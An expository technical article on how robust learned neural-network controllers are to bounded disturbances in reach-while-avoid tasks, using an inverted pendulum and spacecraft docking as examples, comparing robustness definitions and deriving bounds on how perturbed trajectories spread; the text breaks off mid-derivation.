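# Robustness of learned controllers to bounded disturbances in reach-while-avoid tasks

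## The task, the controller and the disturbance

In a reach-while-avoid task, a controller must bring a system from any of a given set of starting states into a goal region without letting it pass through an unsafe region on the way. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a self-driving car that has to reach its destination without leaving its lane. Engineers now often train neural networks for such tasks instead of writing the control law by hand, and for small systems they can sometimes prove that the trained network succeeds. But the proof concerns a mathematical model, and a real system constantly departs a little from its model. A controller is robust to bounded disturbances if it completes the task whatever these departures are, as long as each one stays below a stated size.

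### The system and the task

The *state* x of a system is a list of numbers that suffices to predict what the system does next. For a pendulum, these are its angle and angular velocity. The *control input* u is whatever the controller can set, such as the torque of a motor. Time runs in steps, and a *transition function* f takes the current state and control input and returns the next state. The controller follows a *policy* π, a function that assigns a control input to every state. When the policy chooses the control inputs, the system is called a *closed loop*, and its next state is f(x, π(x)). Without disturbances, the starting state determines the whole trajectory.

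The task needs three sets of states: the initial set X_I, where the system may start, the goal set X_G and the unsafe set X_U. The unsafe set overlaps neither of the others. Wang, Wu and Singh (2026), in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, require that every trajectory from the initial set satisfy

$$\exists \tau \ge 0:\; x_\tau \in X_G \;\wedge\; \forall t \in [0,\tau]:\; x_t \notin X_U .$$

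The formula means that the state is in the goal set at some step τ and outside the unsafe set at every step from the start through τ. It sets no deadline, and τ may differ between starting states.

Computer scientists call the avoiding part of the task a *safety* property (nothing bad happens) and the reaching part a *liveness* property (something good eventually happens). Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) explain in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* that a finite trajectory ending in a bad state refutes safety, whereas only an infinite trajectory that never meets a good state refutes liveness. If a simulated spacecraft has not docked after 2,000 steps, it may therefore still dock later.

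Papers differ on what they require after the system reaches the goal. The formula above constrains the system only up to τ. Mandal and colleagues require the system to stay out of the unsafe set forever, while Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, end the run at the goal. Stopping at arrival is reasonable for a spacecraft that latches on contact. It is a weak requirement for a pendulum that must stay upright, because the pendulum can satisfy the formula and fall over immediately after reaching the goal.

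### Two running examples

Wang and colleagues test their methods on an inverted pendulum, which a motor must bring upright and nearly to rest, and on a spacecraft that must dock.

| | Inverted pendulum | Two-dimensional docking |
|---|---|---|
| State | angle from upright (rad), angular velocity (rad/s) | position x, y (m), velocity along x and y (m/s) |
| Control input | scaled torque, −1 to 1 | thrust along x and y, −1 to 1 N each |
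| Time step | 0.05 s | 1 s |
| State space | both coordinates within ±0.7 | unbounded |
| Initial set | both coordinates within ±0.3 | position within ±1 m on each axis, at rest |
| Goal set | both coordinates within ±0.2 | position within ±0.35 m on each axis, any velocity |
| Unsafe set | angle 0.6 to 0.7 with velocity 0 to 0.7, and the mirror image | position beyond ±2 m, or velocity beyond ±0.5 m/s, on either axis |

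The pendulum has length l = 0.5 m, mass m = 0.15 kg and damping b = 0.1, with gravity g = 10 m/s² and step T = 0.05 s. Writing θ for the angle and ω for the angular velocity, the update is

$$\omega' = (1-b)\,\omega + \left(\frac{1.5\,g\sin\theta}{2l} + \frac{3}{ml^2}\cdot 2u\right)T, \qquad \theta' = \theta + \omega' T .$$

With the constants filled in, this becomes ω′ = 0.9ω + 0.75 sin θ + 8u and θ′ = θ + 0.05ω′. Each step keeps 90% of the velocity, gravity pushes the pendulum further from upright, and the motor adds 8u. The motor is very strong for this task. At an angle of 0.3 rad, gravity adds 0.22 rad/s per step, which a control input of about −0.028 cancels, while full torque would change the velocity by 8 rad/s in one step. An error of 0.01 in the policy's output u therefore changes the next velocity by 0.08 rad/s.

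Under these definitions, the pendulum is unsafe when it leans at least 0.6 rad (about 34 degrees) to one side and is not moving back. The goal square lies inside the initial square, so some starts succeed at step zero, and Wang and colleagues exclude these when they count successes. The pendulum can also leave the state space without entering the unsafe set. If it starts at rest at 0.3 rad with the motor off, after four steps it is at 0.41 rad and moving at 0.83 rad/s, which is over the velocity limit. The definitions assume that f never leads out of the state space, so a proof about this pendulum must also show that the state stays in that space.

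In the docking task a *deputy* spacecraft steers towards a *chief*, which sits at the origin. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, describe the motion by the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations, a standard approximation for two craft on nearby orbits:

$$\ddot{x} = 2n\dot{y} + 3n^2 x + \frac{F_x}{m}, \qquad \ddot{y} = -2n\dot{x} + \frac{F_y}{m} .$$

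One dot marks a velocity and two dots an acceleration. The deputy's mass m is 12 kg, F_x and F_y are the thrusts, and n = 0.001027 rad/s is the chief's orbital rate, so one orbit takes about 102 minutes. Within a few metres of the chief, the orbital terms hardly matter. Full thrust accelerates the deputy by 0.083 m/s², while at a distance of 1 m and a speed of 0.2 m/s the orbital terms contribute about 0.0004 m/s². Over one second, full thrust changes the deputy's velocity by 0.083 m/s and its position by 0.042 m. The deputy behaves much like a puck on frictionless ice, in that an unwanted velocity persists until the thrusters remove it.

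These continuous equations are a better starting point for reproducing the example than the closed-form one-second update printed by Wang and colleagues and in both papers by Mandal's group. In that update, the line for the velocity along x has the thrust F_x in place of F_y and a position in place of a velocity. As printed, one newton along x would add about 162 m/s in a second. The errors are presumably in the typesetting and not in the code, since no controller could dock under such dynamics.

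In the docking task, the goal and unsafe sets overlap, although they should not. For example, a deputy that passes the origin at 1 m/s is in both. The task formula forbids unsafe states even at the moment of arrival, so the deputy has to arrive at no more than 0.5 m/s on each axis.

This speed requirement is still looser than the usual one. The box of Wang and colleagues allows total speeds up to 0.71 m/s, whereas the original benchmark limits the deputy's total speed to 0.2 m/s plus 2n times its distance from the chief, or 0.202 m/s at one metre. In the version that *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) describes, a deputy that moves faster than 0.2 m/s inside the docking region counts as having crashed. A controller that succeeds on Wang and colleagues' docking task may therefore fail the benchmark.

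### Neural-network controllers

In both examples the policy is a neural network, a chain of layers. Each hidden layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector, and replaces every negative entry of the result with zero (the *ReLU* function). The last layer skips the ReLU. *Reinforcement learning* sets the weights. A program runs the simulated system many times, scores each run with a reward, and adjusts the weights to make high scores more frequent. The docking policy has two hidden layers of 20 units and 562 adjustable numbers, while the pendulum policy has two hidden layers of 128 units and 17,025.

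None of these numbers corresponds to a rule such as "brake near the chief". Each hidden unit is either on (it passes its input along) or off (it outputs zero), and for a fixed pattern of on and off units the network is a linear formula that an engineer could check by hand. But the 40 hidden units of the docking policy allow up to 2⁴⁰ patterns, about a trillion, and although many of them never occur, finding out which ones do is laborious too. Checking a property of such a network is NP-complete, as Mandal and colleagues note in their paper on certificates, so every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

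An experiment in the same paper shows that a network's design is a poor guide to its behaviour. The researchers trained docking policies of seven sizes and ran each 4,000 times from positions within 10 m on each axis. A policy with two layers of 4 units kept to the speed limit in every run but docked in only 10% of them. With two layers of 32 units, the policy always docked but kept to the speed limit in only 5% of runs. With two layers of 64 units, it did both in every run, and with two layers of 200 units it kept to the speed limit in 92% of runs. The researchers seem to have trained only one network of each size, in which case some of this variation comes from chance in training rather than from size.

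### The disturbance

Wang and colleagues model the departure from the ideal system as a shift that arrives after each step:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, \pi(x_t)) + d_t, \qquad \lVert d_t \rVert \le \delta .$$

The bars denote a *norm*, a way to measure the length of a list of numbers. The maximum norm is the largest entry, ignoring signs, and the Euclidean norm is ordinary distance. For example, the shift (0.03, −0.04) has length 0.04 in the maximum norm and 0.05 in the Euclidean norm. The number δ is the *disturbance radius*. All points within δ of a given state form a *norm ball*, which is a box in the maximum norm. For δ = 0.01, the box around the pendulum state (0.30, 0.10) contains every state with an angle from 0.29 to 0.31 and a velocity from 0.09 to 0.11.

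The disturbance adds a new shift to the state at every step. These shifts need not average out and may all push in the same direction. At the next step, however, the policy receives the shifted state and can respond to it.

Such shifts have several sources:

- **Model error.** Suppose that the real pendulum is 5% heavier than the modelled one. The torque that should exactly cancel gravity at 0.3 rad then falls short, and the next velocity is off by about 0.011 rad/s.
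- **Actuation noise.** A motor that delivers u + 0.001 instead of u shifts the pendulum's next velocity by 0.008 rad/s and its next angle by 0.0004 rad.
- **The environment.** A gust of wind pushes the pendulum in a way that the equations leave out.
- **A hostile party.** An attacker who knows the state and the policy can pick the most damaging shift at each step. A guarantee that holds for every sequence of shifts covers this attacker too, provided that each shift stays within δ.

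The model's simplicity has two drawbacks. An error in the torque always changes the pendulum's velocity and angle in a ratio of 20 to 1, so the shifts it can cause lie on a line through the box. A guarantee for the whole box also covers shifts that no motor could produce, such as a jump in angle with no change in velocity. A controller may fail on such a jump but handle every shift that its motor can cause. The model also applies the same δ to quantities with different units. In the docking task, δ = 0.01 allows a shift of 1 cm in position, which seems negligible, and a shift of 1 cm/s in velocity, which is 12% of the change that full thrust produces in one step.

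Observation errors are different because they make the policy act on a state that the system is not in. Wang and colleagues list these errors, and deviations in the controller's output, among the problems their work does not address. One can convert either into a state shift with arithmetic like that for the motor above, given the size of the error and, for observation errors, how sharply the policy reacts to it.

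Many papers assume a random disturbance instead. Žikelić and colleagues draw it from a known probability distribution and guarantee success with at least a stated probability. *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) also uses a pendulum, with different constants and sets, and adds a random shift of up to 0.1 to the angle and up to 0.2 to the velocity at each step. These shifts are bounded too, but random and worst-case disturbances with the same bound can have very different effects. If a hundred shifts of size 0.01 add up and each has a random sign, the total is typically about 0.1, whereas an opponent who chooses the signs can make it 1.

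### Reachable sets, over-approximations and Lipschitz constants

With disturbances, one starting state can lead to many trajectories. A *perturbed trajectory* is any sequence of states that the closed loop can produce with shifts of at most δ, and a robust controller has to complete the task along all of them. The *reachable set* at a given step is the set of states that perturbed trajectories can occupy at that step. For example, if a one-dimensional closed loop halves the state and then adds a shift of at most 0.1, the reachable set from x = 1 is the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 after one step and from 0.1 to 0.4 after two. If the closed loop doubled the state instead, the interval would run from 1.9 to 2.1 after one step and from 3.7 to 4.3 after two, which is three times as wide.

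Reachable sets for a neural-network policy rarely have a simple shape, so verification tools compute an *over-approximation*, a simpler set guaranteed to contain the reachable set. If the over-approximation does not overlap the unsafe set, no trajectory enters the unsafe set. An overlap, however, does not prove that the controller is unsafe. For example, suppose the reachable set is the interval from 0.1 to 0.4, the over-approximation is the interval from 0 to 0.5, and all states above 0.45 are unsafe. The over-approximation overlaps the unsafe set, although no trajectory reaches it. Kresse and colleagues likewise note that their tool's failure to certify a controller does not show that the controller is unsafe. Better software cannot remove this difficulty entirely. Exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, which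 means that no algorithm answers the question correctly in every case.

The *Lipschitz constant* of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. The function 3x has Lipschitz constant 3, so inputs 0.01 apart give outputs 0.03 apart. For the pendulum with the torque held fixed, the constant in the maximum norm is 1.65, so two pendulums that differ by 0.01 in angle and in velocity can differ by up to 0.0165 in velocity one step later. In the closed loop, the policy sets the torque according to the state, so its output can differ between the two pendulums. That difference is multiplied by 8 in the next velocity and, depending on its direction, pulls the two pendulums together or drives them further apart. A certificate is a function of the state whose values can prove that the task is completed, and its Lipschitz constant limits how much a shift of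 size δ in the state can change those values.

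## What the definitions of robustness require

Informally, a robust controller completes its task under any disturbance within the bound. This leaves open, for example, whether all trajectories must reach the target by the same time and whether the system may crash after reaching it. Papers differ on these points, often without comment, so two controllers with the same disturbance radius can have quite different guarantees. The definition of Wang and colleagues is a convenient starting point because it is explicit.

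### Definition 4.1

Under Definition 4.1, as they number it, a controller is robust with disturbance radius δ if the following holds for every initial state x₀ in X_I and every sequence of shifts d₀, d₁, … of norm at most δ:

$$\exists \tau \ge 0:\; x_\tau \in X_G \;\wedge\; \forall t \in [0,\tau-2]:\; B_\delta\big(f(x_t,\pi(x_t))\big) \cap X_U = \varnothing .$$

Here B_δ(y) is the norm ball of radius δ around y. The ball in the formula therefore contains every state that the system could occupy one step after x_t. The arrival time τ comes after the starting state and the shifts, so it may differ from one trajectory to the next. (The printed version uses τ for the end of the trajectory before introducing it, which blurs the order a little. But the theorem that goes with the definition treats one trajectory at a time, so this is presumably what it means.)

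The index τ−2 is correct, though it looks like a misprint. The ball around f(x_t, π(x_t)) contains x_{t+1}, so the balls for t = 0 to τ−2 contain the states x₁ to x_{τ−1}. The states x₀ and x_τ need no check because they lie in the initial set and the goal set, and neither set overlaps the unsafe set. A trajectory that reaches the goal set at step 4 therefore has three balls to check, and one that reaches it at step 1 has none.

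Definition 4.1 does not require x_τ to be safe, which matters in the docking task because the goal and unsafe sets overlap. Suppose the deputy moves at 0.49 m/s along x, accelerates, and is inside the goal square one second later at 0.55 m/s, which is over the limit. This fails the original task formula but satisfies Definition 4.1. The excess cannot be large, since full thrust adds only 0.083 m/s in the last step and the shift adds at most δ.

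### The ball condition is redundant

A simpler definition would require every perturbed trajectory to satisfy the original task formula, without mentioning balls. It is equivalent to Definition 4.1 if the unsafe set overlaps neither of the other two sets.

Suppose first that Definition 4.1 holds. Then every perturbed trajectory succeeds, because each state x₁, …, x_{τ−1} lies in a ball that is disjoint from the unsafe set, and x₀ and x_τ are safe for the reason just given.

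Now suppose that every perturbed trajectory succeeds. Take one of them, let τ be the first step at which it is in the goal set, and suppose that for some t < τ the ball around f(x_t, π(x_t)) contains an unsafe state y. The shift from f(x_t, π(x_t)) to y has norm at most δ, so an opponent may choose it. The sequence x₀, …, x_t, y, continued in any way, is another perturbed trajectory. It has not reached the goal set by step t and is in the unsafe set at step t+1, so it fails. This contradicts the assumption, so no such y exists. The argument also covers the ball at t = τ−1, which Definition 4.1 skips.

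The proof shows that all the strength of Wang and colleagues' definition comes from the words "any induced trajectory". They present the neighbourhood around each next state as the difference between their definition and the usual one, but the neighbourhoods matter only if one drops those words and checks the condition along a single simulated run, and then they are far too weak.

For example, a cart advances 1 m per step along a lane. At each step its sideways error y doubles and a shift d is added, so y′ = 2y + d with |d| ≤ 0.01. The shift also changes the forward position by up to 0.01 m per step. The goal begins 9.5 m ahead, and the cart is unsafe when |y| ≥ 0.1. In a simulation without shifts, y stays at zero, every ball extends only 0.01 to either side, and the check succeeds at all ten steps. But if each shift is +0.01, the error is 0.01, 0.03, 0.07 and then 0.15, so the cart is unsafe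 at step 4. The single-run check misses this failure because it allows for only one shift at a time, and the effects of successive shifts add up.

### When to arrive and what happens afterwards

Definitions also differ in what they demand of each perturbed trajectory. The table lists five versions.

| Requirement | What every perturbed trajectory must do |
|---|---|
| Reach-while-avoid | be in the goal set at some step τ and safe through τ |
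| Reach-while-avoid with a deadline | the same, with τ no later than a fixed step T |
| Simultaneous arrival | be in the goal set at one fixed step T and safe through T |
| Reach, and avoid for ever | be in the goal set at some step and safe at every step |
| Reach-avoid-stay | be safe at every step, and in the goal set at every step from some τ on |

Simultaneous arrival implies arrival by a deadline, which implies plain reach-while-avoid. Reach-avoid-stay implies reaching the goal and forever avoiding the unsafe set, which also implies plain reach-while-avoid. None of these implications holds in reverse, as one example shows. A point on a line starts at 9 and moves left by 1 per step, and a disturbance changes each step by at most 0.1 in either direction, so the steps are between 0.9 and 1.1 long. The goal is the interval from −1.1 to 0, which is too wide for the point to jump over.

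Every trajectory arrives at step 9 or step 10, so T = 10 is a valid deadline. But the trajectories are never all in the goal at the same step. At step 9 they occupy the interval from −0.9 to 0.9, and at step 10 the interval from −2 to 0. A verification tool that computes the reachable set step by step, and requires the whole set to fit inside the goal at some step, would never report success. If the point may start at any positive number, every trajectory still arrives, but no single deadline holds for all of them. If everything below −3 is unsafe, each trajectory satisfies plain reach-while-avoid but becomes unsafe within four steps of arriving. If nothing is unsafe, the point satisfies the avoid condition forever but does not stay in the goal.

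This example has no common deadline because its initial set is unbounded. If the initial set is closed and bounded, the closed loop is continuous, and the goal set is open, then by compactness arrival times that are each finite have a common upper bound. The goal sets of the pendulum and the docking task include their boundaries, so this argument applies to them only if the controller drives the state into the interior.

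A deadline makes failure observable, because a run that has not arrived by step T is a counterexample. Wang and colleagues require runs to arrive within 200 steps in their simulations, but their definition has no deadline. Their certificates do imply one. The value of such a certificate starts at no more than β, cannot drop below c and falls by at least ε per step, so the system arrives within (β − c)/ε steps. This is a very weak bound with their settings, which are β = 1, a value of −10 for goal states, and ε = 10⁻⁶ when searching for the largest certified δ. Since c is then at most −10, the bound is at least 11 million steps, or about four months for a docking manoeuvre with one-second steps. The real arrival times are presumably far shorter, but the certificate does not prove it.

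The task definition of Mandal and colleagues requires permanent avoidance of the unsafe states, but their lemma and its proof cover the trajectory only until it enters the goal set, because the certificate has to decrease only outside the goal. Wang and colleagues state in their theorem that the trajectory will never enter the unsafe region, but their proof also stops at the first arrival in the goal. Neither gap matters if the run ends on arrival. Otherwise, one more condition would close both gaps, which is that from any goal state with value at most β, all possible next states also have value at most β. The system could then never reach an unsafe state, because its value would never rise above β and every unsafe state has a higher value. It might leave the goal, but it would always come back, since the certificate decreases outside the goal.

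Staying in the goal is harder. Chenevert, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Reach-Avoid-Stay Problems Using Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients*, give the example of an air taxi that has to hold its position above a landing pad, where a controller trained only to reach the target may drift in and out of it. In the docking task, full thrust decelerates the deputy by 0.083 m/s², so a deputy that enters the 0.7 m goal square head-on can stop inside it only if it is slower than about 0.34 m/s. At the speed limit of 0.5 m/s, stopping takes 1.5 m. From some safe states in the goal, therefore, the deputy cannot avoid leaving it.

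Chenevert and colleagues solve the problem in two stages. They first look for the largest part of the target in which some policy can keep the system under any disturbance. They then train a second policy to reach that part, and switch policies on arrival. They define τ as a time after which the system stays in the target, not necessarily the time it first arrives, so a deputy that overshoots, turns round and settles has completed the task.

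### What the opponent may do

In Definition 4.1 the shifts may change in any way from step to step. Some definitions allow only a constant disturbance, which is a weaker requirement. In the closed loop x′ = −x + d, starting from zero, a constant shift of 0.01 makes the state alternate between 0.01 and 0. If the shift instead alternates between 0.01 and −0.01, the state goes 0.01, −0.02, 0.03, −0.04 and so on, growing in magnitude without limit. A controller could therefore pass every test with an actuator whose error is constant and still fail under vibration.

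Whether the opponent chooses the disturbance before or after the controller acts can also matter. Suppose the controller can move a point anywhere, a shift of up to 0.1 in either direction is then added, and the goal is the interval from −0.05 to 0.05. If the controller is given the shift in advance, it can cancel it and land on zero. If it has to commit first, it cannot guarantee arrival at any step, because the possible landing points span 0.2 and the goal is only 0.1 wide. Wang and colleagues add the shift after the control input, and Chenevert and colleagues let the disturbance respond to the control in their min-max recursion. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also uses this order, but its model counts the opponent's deviations, so the best decision can depend on the current count as well as the state.

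For a fixed deterministic policy, it makes no difference whether the opponent plans all shifts in advance or reacts at each step, because reacting still produces some sequence of shifts, and the definition already covers every sequence. The opponent also needs no memory. If a trajectory fails, one can cut out its loops until it either visits no state twice or repeats one loop forever, and a rule that picks the shift from the current state alone can produce the trajectory that remains. Advance knowledge matters when the policy acts at random, or when one is still searching for a policy.

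Even if a controller succeeds with probability one against random disturbances, it may not be robust. For example, each shift might be positive or negative with equal probability, with the system reaching the target on the first positive shift. The system then reaches the target with probability one, but an opponent who always chooses negative shifts can keep it out forever. Conversely, a controller that is robust with radius δ succeeds with probability one against any random shifts that never exceed δ.

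Robustness with radius δ implies robustness with any smaller radius in the same norm. The box of radius δ contains the Euclidean ball of radius δ, so a guarantee in the maximum norm also holds in the Euclidean norm with the same radius. Converting a Euclidean guarantee to the maximum norm requires dividing the radius by the square root of the number of coordinates, which halves it for the four-dimensional docking task.

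### Errors in observation, action and model

All this concerns shifts of the true state. If a sensor is wrong instead, the system is in state x but the policy receives x + e, so the next state is f(x, π(x + e)). One can write this as the undisturbed next state plus a shift d:

$$d = f(x,\pi(x+e)) - f(x,\pi(x)), \qquad \lVert d\rVert \le L_u\,\lVert \pi(x+e)-\pi(x)\rVert \le L_u L_\pi \lVert e\rVert .$$

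L_u is the Lipschitz constant of f in the control input with the state held fixed, and L_π is the Lipschitz constant of the policy. Both have to be valid wherever the system may go, and their norms have to match. A controller that is robust to state shifts of δ is therefore also robust to observation errors of up to δ/(L_u L_π).

For the pendulum, L_u is 8 in the maximum norm because the velocity update contains the term 8u. A radius of δ = 0.01 therefore covers observation errors up to 0.00625 if the policy's Lipschitz constant is 0.2, but only up to 0.000625 if it is 2. In the docking task, L_u is about 0.083 because the thrusters are weak, so the same δ covers observation errors about a hundred times larger for a policy with the same Lipschitz constant.

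Neural network policies often have a large L_π, but a second conversion does not involve L_π. Let z = x + e be the observed state and ē the largest possible error. The next observed state differs from f(z, π(z)) by at most (L_x + 1)ē, where L_x is the Lipschitz constant of f in the state with the control input held fixed. The L_xē term comes from the current error and the ē term from the next one. The observed state therefore behaves like a system with state shifts of at most that size, and the true state is always within ē of it. To use this conversion, one proves robustness to these shifts with the initial and unsafe sets enlarged by ē and the goal set shrunk by ē. For the pendulum, L_x is 1.65, so the shift is at most 2.65ē, which is a better bound than the first conversion gives whenever L_π exceeds about 0.33.

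Neither conversion can be reversed. A policy that ignores its sensors has L_π = 0 and tolerates any observation error. The cart whose sideways error doubles may be running such a policy, but small shifts in its true state make it fail.

If the motor delivers u + a instead of u, the next state shifts by at most L_u‖a‖. Errors in the model's parameters cause shifts that depend on the state and the action. For example, if the pendulum is 5% heavier than modelled, the term 8u becomes about 7.62u, which shifts the next velocity by 0.38 times |u|. A guarantee with δ = 0.01 covers this only while the torque stays below about 0.026, and at full torque the shift is 38 times too large. A guarantee against arbitrary shifts of 0.38 would be much stronger than the problem requires, because the extra mass is constant and the shifts it causes can't vary arbitrarily.

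### The state-adversarial decision process

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) develops a theory for the observation version, based on the *Markov decision process*, the standard model in reinforcement learning. An agent picks an action in each state, receives a reward, and moves to a next state with a probability that depends on the state and the action. The agent's *value* is the expected sum of its rewards, discounted by a further factor γ below 1 at each step. The *state-adversarial* version adds an opponent ν that replaces the observed state s with some ν(s) from a permitted set B(s). The agent acts on ν(s), while the system continues from the true state s. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) notes that most related research takes B(s) to be a maximum-norm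 ball around the true state.

In the older *robust Markov decision process*, the agent sees the true state and the opponent chooses the transition probabilities from a permitted set. Zhang and colleagues consider this model more suitable for changes in physical parameters such as mass or length. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns against confusing it with the newer model, since some papers use "robust reinforcement learning" to mean the older one. Definition 4.1 belongs with the older model because its perturbations move the system itself, even though the term "state perturbations" sounds like the newer one.

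Zhang and colleagues assume that the opponent always makes the same replacement in the same state. The worst-case value of a fixed policy can then be computed by repeated updates that are guaranteed to converge. Finding the best policy is much harder. In an ordinary decision process, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one, but this no longer holds with an opponent. In their three-state counterexample, the opponent makes the agent mistake one state for another, and the policy that is optimal without an opponent receives no reward, while a policy that acts at random receives some because it ignores its observations. They also prove that there may be no policy that is best in every state at once, since improving the value of one state can lower that of another.

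Their bound on the damage is more encouraging in form than in size. The loss in value is at most

$$2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}\; \max_{s}\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big),$$

where R_max is the largest reward in absolute value and D_TV, the *total variation distance*, measures how much the action probabilities differ on a scale from 0 to 1. For γ = 0.99 the factor in front is about 19,800 R_max. But no two values can differ by more than 200 R_max in the first place, so the bound is informative only if D_TV is below about 0.01. For a policy that adds Gaussian noise to a single action, this means that an observation error may move the average action by at most 2.5% of the noise's standard deviation. For a deterministic policy D_TV is 1 as soon as the action changes at all, and the bound is empty. The theorem does explain why it helps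 to train policies that react little to small changes in their input, but it will rarely certify anything.

These results do not establish reach-while-avoid in the sense of Definition 4.1, because they concern expected reward, and an agent with high expected reward can still crash occasionally. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) also concerns reward, but it fixes the loss that the user will accept and studies the largest deviation in the sensor model that keeps the loss within that limit. In its "sticky" version, the opponent cannot change the deviation after choosing it, which suits a miscalibrated sensor better than an attacker.

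### Guarantees that weaken gradually

So far a controller has either met a definition or failed it. A robust controller may therefore be useless just above its δ, and nothing in Definition 4.1 excludes this. *Input-to-state safety* addresses the problem by letting the guaranteed region grow with the disturbance. Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, work in continuous time and describe the safe set by a function h that is zero on its boundary and positive inside. The safe set is input-to-state safe if, for all disturbances up to some limit, no trajectory leaves the larger set

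$$C_d = \{x : h(x) + \gamma(\lVert d\rVert_\infty) \ge 0\}.$$

In this formula, γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0, not the discount factor, and ‖d‖∞ is the largest size the disturbance reaches. Without a disturbance, C_d is the original safe set. The disturbance is added to the control input, as in *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026). *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters* (2021) uses the name "disturbance-to-state safety" instead of "input-to-state safety" because "input" normally means the control.

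Kolathaya and Ames illustrate the idea with the system ẋ = −x + x²u, where x must not exceed 2. If the controller does nothing, x decays to zero and the system is safe. But direct integration shows that with a constant disturbance of 1 in the input, a trajectory from x = 2 reaches infinity after ln 2, or about 0.69, time units. With no control, the velocity at x = 2 is −2 + 4d, so x stays within the limit for every disturbance up to 0.5, but a constant disturbance of 0.51 makes it grow without bound from x = 2. Their modified controller u = −x² guarantees x ≤ 2 + d²/4, which is 2.25 for d = 1.

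The guarantee is quite pessimistic here. With the modified controller, the velocity at x = 2 is −18 + 4d, so the state cannot leave the safe set unless the disturbance exceeds 4.5. At that disturbance, the guaranteed limit is already about 7. This robustness requires control effort, since the controller applies an input of −4 at x = 2 even when there is no disturbance.

The designer can partly choose how fast the guarantee weakens as disturbances grow. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021) replaces a fixed setting with an adjustable function. In the inverted-pendulum example of *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022), the amount by which h may fall below zero is proportional to δ², so with a constant setting, doubling the disturbance quadruples that amount.

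Input-to-state safety implies ordinary robust avoidance only if there is a buffer between the safe set and the unsafe set. If no state with h ≥ −m is unsafe, the system never enters the unsafe set under any disturbance d that is within the limit and satisfies γ(‖d‖∞) ≤ m. For the modified controller above, with unsafe states beyond 2.25, this gives a certified radius of 1. If the unsafe set begins at the edge of the safe set, the enlarged region overlaps the unsafe set, and the definition permits violations that Definition 4.1 forbids. Input-to-state safety also does not guarantee that the system reaches a goal.

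Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2021), in *Failing with Grace*, also accept violations of limited size, but these come from imperfect training, as their model contains no disturbance. They train a neural network to steer a polygonal robot among obstacles. They divide the safe states into cells, over-approximate where the closed loop can take each cell, and measure how much of the result overlaps the unsafe set. Training then penalises the overlap, and the program subdivides cells where the overlap shows that more precision is needed. Any overlap left after training bounds the possible violations and shows where they could occur, though part of it may be due to the over-approximation and not to the controller. The guarantee again doesn't cover reaching the goal, for which they rely on the network's fit to example trajectories that end there.

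## Mathematical bounds on how far perturbed trajectories spread

Definition 4.1 covers infinitely many sequences of shifts, so nobody can check them one at a time. One alternative is to bound the distance between each perturbed trajectory and the undisturbed one from the same starting state. If the undisturbed trajectory ends well inside the goal set and stays well away from the unsafe set, and every perturbed trajectory stays close to it, then they all succeed. Wang and colleagues remark that reachable sets "may grow exponentially", which would make this approach useless after a few dozen steps. Whether they do depends on the closed loop, and sometimes the calculated bounds grow exponentially even though the actual sets do not.

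### The growth recurrence

Write F(x) = f(x, π(x)) for one undisturbed step of the closed loop, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of F in the norm that measures the shifts. Let r_k be the largest distance at step k between a perturbed trajectory and the undisturbed one. A step stretches the existing distance by a factor of at most L, and the new shift adds at most δ:

$$r_{k+1} \le L\,r_k + \delta .$$

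Both trajectories start from the same state, so r₀ = 0, and applying the inequality k times gives r_k ≤ δ(1 + L + L² + … + L^{k−1}). The last shift has had no time to grow, while the closed loop has already stretched the first one k−1 times. Summing the series gives three cases:

$$r_k \le \begin{cases} \delta\,\dfrac{L^k-1}{L-1} & \text{if } L>1,\\[2mm] k\,\delta & \text{if } L=1,\\[1mm] \dfrac{\delta}{1-L} & \text{if } L<1. \end{cases}$$

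If the two trajectories start a distance r₀ apart, the bound increases by L^k r₀. For δ = 0.001 and r₀ = 0, the bounds are as follows.

| L | after 10 steps | after 50 steps | after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.016 | 1.16 | 138 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 0.9 | 0.0065 | 0.00995 | 0.0100 |

For L > 1, reducing the disturbance δ does little to delay the bound's growth. With L = 1.1, the bound passes 0.1 after about 25 steps, and halving δ delays this by 7 steps. With L = 0.9, halving δ halves the bound at every step.

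Some systems reach the bound. The cart whose sideways error doubles at each step has L = 2, and if every shift is +δ, its error after k steps is exactly δ(2^k − 1). Other systems stay far below the bound, because the error need not grow by the full factor L at every step.

The bound is loose for the docking deputy with its thrusters off. If one ignores the tiny orbital terms, the deputy's position changes each second by its velocity. An error of 0.01 in both position and velocity becomes a position error of 0.02, so L is 2 in the maximum norm. With δ = 0.001, the recurrence then grows exponentially and allows a spread of more than a kilometre after 20 seconds. The actual velocity error grows to at most 20δ over that time, and the position error grows quadratically to at most δ(1 + 2 + … + 20) = 210δ, or 21 cm.

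### The same bound in continuous time

Controllers usually run in steps, but physical laws are usually differential equations. Suppose that ẋ = F(x) + w, where F now gives the velocity of the state and the disturbance w has norm at most w̄. If two trajectories separate at a rate of at most c times their distance, their distance r satisfies ṙ ≤ cr + w̄. Dividing by e^{ct} and integrating gives

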